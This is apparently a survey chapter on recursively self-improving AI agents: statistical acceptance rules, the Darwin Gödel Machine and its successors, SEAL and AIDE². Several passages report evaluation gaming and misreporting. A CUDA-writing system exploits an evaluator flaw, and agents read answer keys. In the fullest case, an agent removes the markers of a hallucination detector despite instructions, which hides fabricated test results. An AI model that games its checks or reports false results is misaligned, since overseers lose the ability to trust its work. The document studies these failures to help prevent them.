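Developers have to decide how large an improvement must be before they believe it. A long-running loop needs a stricter rule than a single experiment because each test is another chance to accept a worthless change. If each worthless change has a 5% chance of passing, a loop that tests 40 of them has an 87% chance of accepting at least one.

Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the risk over the system's whole life. The developers choose a total error budget $\delta$, such as 5%, and the system spends part of it on every test. One possible schedule gives test number $k$ the error rate

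$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test is allowed a 0.025 probability of passing a change that isn't an improvement, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. These probabilities never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests are run, so the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most 5%.

The guarantee holds only if the system fixes the candidate before it sees the new test data and counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. The system must also have no way to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher. The guarantee covers only the quantity the test measures, so it doesn't protect against a badly chosen objective.

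Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a small problem where they knew the right answers, which was to choose settings for a numerical method that calculates areas under curves. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, a system that relied on a quick screening test accepted at least one change that was no improvement. With the statistical rule, this happened in none of the 2,000 runs. The share of tasks solved at the end rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the rule needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

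Most of that benefit came from having a proper second test, and the lifetime budget added little. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate also made no errors in the 2,000 runs, did very slightly better at the end and used less computation. With a stricter accuracy requirement for the numerical method, even the quick screening made no errors, so the extra testing achieved nothing.

Strict rules also reject real improvements. In one simulated setting, a small real gain had a 29% chance of passing an ordinary 5% test, but less than a 5% chance at the stricter level the budget allows for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each attempt has limited strength, the expected number of changes the system ever accepts is finite, so a loop with this kind of guarantee needs stronger and stronger evidence to keep accepting changes.

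An experiment with an image classifier applied the rule to a real training run. The system trained three copies of the classifier with different learning rates, picked the best on development data and tested it on 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool of images. In the first round, the best copy gained 11.7 percentage points on the development data and 11.9 on the fresh draws, so the system kept the change. In the second round, the new candidate was ahead of its parent by 0.43 points on the development data. On the fresh draws, it corrected 401 of its parent's errors but made 405 new ones, so the system kept the parent.

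### When the search games the evaluator

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a flaw in the test itself. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. Sakana reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside programmers soon found that some of these results were false, and that one kernel was about three times slower than the code it was meant to beat.

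Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel that computes nothing can pass such a check if the memory it returns still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation, and it will be extremely fast. The system could exploit the flaw without any intention to cheat, because it kept whatever scored well, and searching many programs is an effective way to find a test's weak points. A 100-fold speed-up over code that experts had already optimised should have prompted someone to read the kernel.

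*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports similar failures in systems that rewrite their own prompts for reviewing contracts, legal compliance and code. Over several months, the evaluation failed in eleven ways, including biased judges, faulty metrics and wrong reference answers. Some agents got perfect scores by reading answer keys left in their working environment. One pass rate was 100% when the true capability was 68%.

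Rewriting the judge's instructions helped only up to a point, and the one reliable gain came from making the judge write its output in a set order. Wahi concludes that a model's verdict should be advice, and that fixed checks the judge can't overrule should decide what to keep. This is sensible where such checks exist, but a learned judge is useful partly because it can assess qualities that no fixed check covers.

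Keeping the evaluator out of an agent's reach prevents the agent from tampering with it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, tampered with a detector meant to catch its false reports. Hiding the evaluation results also helps. AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own code, never sees the grade that decides which versions survive, and Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that AIDE²'s reward hacking rate on one set of held-out tasks fell from 55% to 32%. But an agent can still exploit a flaw in a hidden test if the same trick works on the tests it can see.

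A system can sometimes detect that its own score has become misleading. Chen and colleagues describe one that managed the further training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help. Its internal score reached record highs while its results on an outside benchmark stayed flat. The system then began to treat a high internal score as a reason to doubt a candidate, which it could do only because it also had the outside results.

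### Loops that learn from their own labels

When a model trains on its own judgements, errors in those judgements end up in its weights. Suppose a model with no answer key answers each yes-or-no question nine times and trains on the majority answer. The majority will be right about 73% of the time on a question the model gets right 60% of the time, but only about 27% of the time on one it gets right 40% of the time. Training on these labels makes the model more consistent on both questions, but its average accuracy stays at 50%.

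An evaluator that measures agreement or confidence would record this as progress. Chen and colleagues call the result a "self-confirming loop" and cite work by Tan and colleagues on models that reward their own answers. When the reward depends on confidence, training most strongly reinforces the model's most confident mistakes. Self-labelling can still raise accuracy if the model is right more often than wrong on most questions, which is one reason some of these methods work.

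Variety can also decay. Suppose one document in a thousand concerns a rare subject, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces the proportions correctly on average, there is a 37% chance that none of the documents will mention the subject. The successor then has nothing to learn it from, and neither do later models trained only on its output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this loss of rare material in a *Nature* paper and named it model collapse.

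Researchers disagree about whether collapse threatens practical systems. Those who think it does cite theoretical arguments, including Hector Zenil's that a loop degenerates if its share of outside information falls towards zero. Others answer that no developer has to run such a loop, since real data, filters and tests can all bring in outside information. Chen and colleagues accept both points, concluding that purely closed loops do degrade but that nobody knows how little outside information is enough to prevent it.

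A model can get worse during training even when its evaluator is reliable. In one case in the survey, a model was trained to write code with a reward that depended only on whether the code worked. Its success rate climbed and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods of keeping the model close to its earlier version didn't prevent this. The reward was accurate, so the training process was at fault, and only regular testing of the whole model would have caught the problem in time.

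### What checking costs

More testing takes more computing, and the computing a loop uses to check its improvements can easily outweigh the gains from them. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures this for agents that learn from their tasks while the model's weights stay fixed. The "RSI Tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses to propose, test and write improvements, including those it rejects, rather than to do its tasks.

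Zhang and colleagues compared three elaborate ways of improving an agent with a very simple one. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the agent's harness, and EvoSkill builds up a collection of reusable instructions. All three test their changes by rerunning the agent on tasks it has already done. The simple method keeps a note of at most 2,048 tokens, revises it after failures and never tests it. The comparison used two models, 105 programming tasks from seven software projects and 89 command-line tasks, and each task was scored before the agent could learn from it.

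| Method | Verification as a share of the RSI Tax | RSI Tax compared with the cost of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 74.8% | 1.1 to 3.3 times |
| EvoSkill | 78.1% | 1.4 to 3.9 times |
| RRSI | 93.6% | 1.3 to 3.5 times |
| Simple note | none | under 0.4% |

Across all the experiments, testing used about 48–61% of the tokens the three elaborate methods consumed. In one set of tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its existing collections of instructions and 182 million to do the tasks. The simple note used 66–71% fewer tokens in total than the elaborate methods. It also had the highest accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and task set, and tied for the highest in the fourth.

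The savings are too large to be chance, but the differences in accuracy are less certain. Each combination has about 100 tasks, so a single score has a standard deviation of nearly five percentage points, and the note's average lead over an agent that learns nothing was 4.7 points. Zhang and colleagues tested only one order of the command-line tasks and say that repeated runs are needed.

The results also don't show that verification is wasteful in general, because the elaborate methods tested each change on only two or four earlier tasks. With four tasks and an even chance of solving each, the score has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the test can barely distinguish a good change from a useless one. A larger test would have provided better evidence, but these methods already used a lot of resources and would have needed even more.

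Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends largely on how long a change stays in use. On the 89 command-line tasks with the DeepSeek model, Meta-Harness used about 184 million tokens to do the work, compared with 214 million for the simple note, a saving of roughly 0.34 million per task. Its RSI Tax was 578 million tokens. If it had then stopped looking for improvements and the saving had continued, it would have needed about 1,700 tasks to recover those tokens. A company that handles thousands of similar tasks a day would reach this point almost immediately, while an agent on a short project never would. A new optimiser or a change to a model's weights may stay in use across many training runs or millions of conversations, so even a test that takes a lot of computation can be worthwhile.

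## Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's harness is ordinary software, so the agent can edit it like any other software. In the usual loop, the agent edits a copy of its harness to fix a weakness that showed up in earlier tasks. A test program then runs the edited copy on programming problems. If the copy does well enough, it becomes a starting point for further edits and makes those edits itself. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so only the harness improves.

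The loop goes back to STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023. An improver in STOP is a short program that takes another program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best one. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve. The score of an improver $I$ is the average result it achieves on a set $D$ of ordinary tasks:

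$$\hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s)\big)$$

where $s$ is a task's starting program and $u$ its scoring function. With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds and adopted standard search methods such as simulated annealing. With the weaker GPT-3.5 it got worse, so the loop only worked with a good enough model.

Gödel Agent, by Yin and colleagues, combined the improver and the problem solver in one program. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent uses monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory while the program runs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent can also edit its own modification procedure.

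### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the tasks used to score self-rewriting agents don't always require the skills needed for self-improvement. They therefore scored their agents on programming, which is also the skill an agent uses to edit its own harness. Their system replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with test results.

The first agent was deliberately basic. It was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The researchers used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to resolve real issues in Python projects, while Polyglot consists mostly of single-file exercises in six programming languages. On Polyglot, o3-mini did the exercises and Claude edited the agent's code.

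Each of the 80 rounds begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. Agent $i$ is chosen with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent with a score of 50% and four such children has a weight of 0.1. One with a score of 30% and no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

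Another model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It writes a request for one general improvement, in the form of an issue filed on a software project. The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code. The resulting child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents attempt another 140. A child that can edit code enters the archive even if it scores below its parent.

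After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. The starting agent scored 14.0% on those tasks, so they weren't noticeably easier than the full benchmark, and the drop to 30.7% probably reflects lucky selection and adaptation to them. The SWE-bench figure isn't corrected for these effects.

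The most influential edit on SWE-bench replaced whole-file overwriting with a command that swaps one exact piece of text for another, and makes no change if the text appears more than once. Many later agents descended from the one with this command. Other edits let the agent view selected lines of a file, or made it try again when its solution was empty or changed only test files. Another edit had the agent produce several solutions and use a model to pick the best. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored below their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

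Human-built coding agents already had tools like these. OpenHands, the best open-source agent with checked results, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore roughly caught up with human designers, and part of its improvement came from starting with an agent that could do little.

### Ablations and cost

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

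| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later one, and the system made almost no progress.

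The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most informative about recursion. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain, without an improved editor. The full system gained 11 points more, which is evidence that self-improvement helped. In the full system, 51.3% of child agents could also still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits.

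However, the versions ran for the same number of rounds but had different budgets. The full system took about two weeks and $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the versions without self-improvement or the archive cost about $10,000 each. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks. The fixed editor's gains had already tapered off, so another $12,000 might not have helped it much, but a swap test would have required equal budgets.

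The model that diagnosed failures also saw the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no memorised answers. But the same tasks guided the search, so the 50.0% is not a held-out score.

### How an agent defeated a check for made-up results

In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, using only three SWE-bench tasks per agent.

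To detect made-up results, the harness added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran. The model tended to imitate its log, so a marker in the model's own text showed that a report was false. An agent could score up to 2 points, for avoiding false reports and for using real tools in every call to the model.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried measures such as deleting invented results from the text. Another agent got a perfect score after only two edits. It had removed the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them, so the false reports continued undetected.

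The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they found that such hacking was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it was not enough, however, because the detector relied on markers in the harness, which the agent could edit. The cheating agent also scored higher than the honest one, and only an inspection of the code showed what had happened.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

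SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, came out shortly before the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) says that SICA also has a single agent that does the tasks and edits its own full codebase. Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, who built SICA, reported that its score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified. SICA builds on its best version so far. Zhang and colleagues imitated this rule by always making the highest scorer the parent.

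The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both favour agents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that code well will have descendants that also code well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with the best score among their descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA. On Polyglot, it was 0.383 and 0.274.

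The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It pools their test results:

$$\text{estimated potential} = \frac{\text{tasks the clade solved}}{\text{tasks the clade attempted}}$$

The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours parents whose clades, meaning the agent and its descendants, have a high success rate. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 26 of 40. The machine would usually pick B as the next parent, despite A's higher score, because the success rate is 60% for B's clade and 32% for A's. The choice is partly random, so agents with few test results also get a chance. Wang and colleagues found that the clade estimate had a correlation with the descendants' best score of 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot, after they excluded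 test results that would have revealed the answer.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also reduces testing by running one task at a time, so it can abandon an agent after a few failures, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a batch of tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, it has about 55 agents, averaging roughly 15 tests each.

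Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead in accuracy over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The time saving is more convincing, although part of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from the better choice of parents.

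Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew every agent's true potential could act as a Gödel machine would. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's performance matters. The Huxley-Gödel Machine only estimates that potential, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Making the editing routine editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into a request for an improvement, and the agent can't change it. The procedure is also specific to programming. If the tasks were writing poetry, an agent could get better at poetry without getting better at editing its code.

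*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) combines the part that does tasks and the part that edits agents into one program. The editing part can rewrite any of this program, including itself. It starts with a simple instruction to modify the code, the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. The method still uses the archive, and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed in the main experiments.

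On programming, this more general system did about as well as the original. It rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the Darwin Gödel Machine had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. It did much better on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. These are median scores on held-out tasks over five runs:

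| System | Paper acceptance | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with people adapting it to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, editing part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent's zeros for paper acceptance exaggerate the improvement. It failed because it didn't put its answers in the required format, and on a yes-or-no question even guesses in the right format would often be correct. The comparison with the manually adapted system is fairer. Hyperagents' lead over that system was not statistically significant, so they roughly matched its performance without needing human customisation.

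The editing part also wrote code to track scores across rounds and to store lessons from earlier attempts. In one stored note, it wrote that the agent from round 55 predicted acceptance most accurately but rejected too many papers, and proposed combining that agent's critical reasoning with the better balance of the agent from round 64.

To test whether these habits helped elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the editing part and gave it 50 rounds to improve the part that does the grading. The original editing part achieved a median gain of 0.0, and the evolved agents gained 0.630. Almost all the benefit came from better editing, since moving only the evolved editing part gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the part that does tasks gave 0.100.

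This is good evidence that an improved editor can be useful outside the tasks on which it developed. But the starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. The advantage also faded. When the whole system could keep changing for 200 rounds, it reached 0.640 when it started from the evolved agents and 0.610 when it started from the original one, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

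### Selection without testing candidates

All these systems use a lot of compute to run new agents on benchmark tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a method that rewrites an agent without these benchmark runs. In each of ten rounds, a language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. ELITE applies each improvement to a separate copy of that agent. The model then compares the seven modified copies, looking for changes that work together, overlap, conflict, add needless complexity or are unfinished. It writes one new agent that combines the compatible changes.

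Simple automatic checks still confirm that a program compiles, loads, and keeps the functions that other code needs. The combined agent must also pass a short test of its main operations, and if it fails, the parent stays. No check measures how well the agent solves programming tasks.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two earlier systems on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, and on samples from the other two benchmarks. These are averages of three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

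| System | Pro | Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

The two earlier systems were slightly ahead on Pro, but they had used those 60 tasks to guide their searches. On Verified and Polyglot, which none of the systems had used, their gains almost disappeared, while ELITE kept a clear improvement. Much of what the earlier systems learned in this experiment was apparently specific to the 60 tasks. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again did worse than the earlier systems on Pro and better on the other benchmarks. However, the earlier systems had only one run each, and their gains transferred somewhat better than with the first model.

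Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Ren and colleagues kept the seven separate programs but tested them on 30 Pro tasks and selected the highest scorer. They ran this version once, and it scored higher than the full method on Pro (91.7%) but lower on Verified (70.0%) and Polyglot (62.0%).

The automatic checks were essential. Without them, ELITE averaged 59.4% on Pro, slightly below the starting agent, and did much worse on the other benchmarks. Reading code evidently works well for finding useful changes but can miss fatal mistakes. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven candidates scored between 76.7% and 83.3% when the researchers tested them afterwards, while the seventh scored 3.3%.

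Gains in that run slowed quickly. The first accepted agent raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. Two of those updates made the agent worse, which ELITE could not detect.

### Whether a fixed model sets a ceiling

The main objection to all this work is that a better harness only lets a fixed model use more of the ability it already has. Once the model can use all of that ability, further edits should help little. A new model may also make the edits unnecessary, either because it needs less help or because its developers trained it to work with similar tools.

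A rough comparison supports the objection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues' starting agent used the same basic harness and solved 64.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash before any self-improvement. The task samples differ, but changing the model seems to have raised the score more than 80 rounds of edits did.

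Transfer tests show whether edits are useful beyond the model and tasks for which a search selected them. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' experiments, the results varied a great deal:

| Where the agent evolved | Where it was tested | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
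| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench is the best evidence against the objection. The newer model did no better than the old one in the basic harness but gained even more from the evolved harness, so some edits removed an obstacle that a stronger model alone did not overcome. By contrast, the edits made for o3-mini on Polyglot barely helped the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, which fits their SWE-bench results much better than their Polyglot results.

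Wang and colleagues found more modest but useful transfer. They evolved an agent with GPT-5 mini on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark, raising its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On unseen tasks from SWE-bench Lite, it scored 40.1%. With the same model, its starting agent scored 34.8% and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6%. With GPT-5, the evolved agent scored 48.8%, just ahead of SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet at 48.3%, but that comparison doesn't show which harness is better because the models differ.

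Recent models still benefit from better harnesses. Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to mini-swe-agent, an established human-built harness, with Claude Opus 5.5. After six accepted updates, its score had risen from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. This result is more convincing than the earlier ones because neither the model nor the harness was weak at the start, but it comes from only one series of updates.

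The gains can be larger on long tasks, where agents lose track of what remains to be done. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, which changes only the part of the harness that handles memory. Recuris keeps a list of unfinished goals, retrieves stored skills when they become relevant, and accepts a change to the memory only after testing it on held-out tasks. On simulated retail customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded 87.9% of the time with Recuris and 72.4% without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose 17.8 points to 76.1%. People designed the memory's structure and the procedure for improving it, so self-improvement accounts for only part of these gains.

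The ceiling therefore depends on the model and the task, and current models haven't reached it on every task. But the harness can't make up for abilities the model lacks unless a tool or stored note can supply them. In principle, an agent that writes code could also write a training script and produce a better model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for later work because of the computation it needs, and Wang and colleagues also list changing the weights as a next step.

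### Letting a model change its own weights

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, changes the model's weights. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and can also contain instructions for the update, such as the learning rate. To learn the content of a passage, for example, the model lists facts that follow from it. Ordinary training on these facts then updates the weights.

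An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and the loop trains a separate copy of the model on each one and tests the copies with questions about the passage. The model then learns to write self-edits more like the ones that worked best. This outer loop is recursive because the model gets better at producing its own training data.

Zweiger and colleagues tested whether a model with 7 billion parameters could answer questions about a passage without having it in front of it:

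| Training before the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and notes after SEAL's outer loop | 47.0% |

The outer loop accounts for the rise from 39.7% to 47.0%, and it made a small model's notes about as good as a much larger model's. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, the self-edits specified how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. The success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it. That test used only a few puzzles, chosen because a small model could solve them with the right training.

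SEAL's main problem is forgetting. When the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. The outer loop rewards a self-edit only for how well the model answers questions about the new passage, so it does not penalise the loss of older knowledge. Testing is also slow, at 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, because each test requires a training run.

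Updating fewer weights is one way to limit forgetting. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes methods that update a model while it is in use, by changing only certain layers, a small add-on called an adapter, or all the weights. SEAL already trains adapters, so a small update is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. An archive doesn't solve the problem as easily as it does for harness code, because restoring an older copy of the weights recovers what the model learned from the first passage but removes what it has learned since.

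## Whether an improved agent is a better improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors produced better agents over many rounds, but a fixed improver can do that too. A swap test can check for recursive gain by having an improved agent and the agent that produced it each run the next round from the same starting point with the same resources. To show recursive gain, the improved agent has to get the better result.

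An ordinary run can't show whether an improved agent is a better improver, because the improver and the system it works on change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks far better, although the two are equally good. More runs of the same kind don't help, because the two improvers never work on the same system.

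In September 2026 Dhruv Srikanth and four colleagues published the most direct attempt at this comparison, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an AI research agent. All five work at Weco AI, whose research agent is the paper's human-engineered baseline, so the comparison is not independent.

### Two loops

In the inner loop, a research agent $a$ improves the code for a task $t$, such as training a model to a high accuracy. It starts from existing code $x_0$ and keeps writing new versions:

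$$x_i = a\big(x_{<i},\, r_t^{\text{pub}}(x_{<i})\big)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all earlier versions and $r_t^{\text{pub}}$ for the public scores, which the agent can see. The agent stops when it has spent a fixed number of dollars on its own tokens and on running its code. It then hands in one version, which gets a private score on held-out data. With $T$ tasks and private scores $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the agent's grade is their average:

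$$g(a) = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T}{T}$$

The outer loop repeats the procedure one level up. An outer agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, and rewrites the best one so far:

$$a_k = a^{\text{out}}\big(a_{<k},\, g(a_{<k})\big)$$

The rewrite replaces the current best agent only if its grade is higher. Every agent has the same budget, so a rewrite can't raise its grade just by using more. The private grade also made a difference in practice, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public scores.

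The tasks came from machine learning, contest-style optimisation and harness design. The first inner agent was a stripped-down version of AIDE, an older Weco agent. The outer agent was the human-engineered one, which Weco's staff had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

The outer agent and both models stayed the same throughout the main run. The outer agent made every edit, and each accepted rewrite became the next agent for it to edit. The run could therefore show that a human-built agent can improve another agent many times, but it could not show recursive gain.

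### The eight-day run

AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and proposed 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of acceptances is weak evidence by itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if 99 proposals were all exactly as good as the original, a loop would still accept 4.2 of them on average because of noise in the scores. It would accept seven or more about one time in nine. In a real loop, many rewrites make the agent worse, so fewer would be accepted by luck, but two or four acceptances are still not strong evidence of improvement.

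Results on tasks that played no part in the selection are better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues used four outside benchmarks: programming-contest problems (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench), a physics-based weather model (WeatherBench 2) and research codebases (FML-Bench). These are average scores with their standard errors, and higher is better:

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
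|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Both improved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the loop found generally useful changes. The agent from step 47 did slightly better than the final agent on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, but the differences were smaller than the measurement error.

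The comparison with the human-engineered agent is less clear. The final agent has a large lead on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent did no better there than the starting agent, so it was a weak baseline. The two are level on FML-Bench, and the final agent's lead on MLE-Bench is about one standard error. Its lead on WeatherBench 2 is large, but it comes from three attempts at a single task.

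The eight days of machine work relied on the two years of engineering, because the agent the engineers had built wrote all the rewrites. The two periods therefore shouldn't be compared as if they were independent.

On ALE-Bench, the final agent also outscored the starting agent when both used Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gains were not specific to Gemini 3 Flash. With $20 per attempt, the final agent scored 1858 with Gemini 3 Flash, while the starting agent scored 1796 with the much stronger Fable 5. On MLE-Bench the benefit was smaller, and with Fable 5 it was within the measurement error.

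### What the loop changed

The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work could descend from one early draft. The final agent labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and usually chooses among them with a bandit algorithm. This is a method for dividing attempts between options whose value is uncertain. The one it uses, UCB1, in its standard form picks the strategy $j$ with the highest value of

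$$\bar r_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the strategy's average score so far, $n_j$ the number of times the agent has tried it and $n$ the number of attempts overall. Suppose that after 30 attempts one strategy has averaged 0.7 over 20 tries and another 0.4 over two. Their values are about 1.28 and 2.24, so the agent tries the neglected strategy next. Every five steps, the agent also takes its best solution and develops it under a different strategy, which helps when the leading one has stalled.

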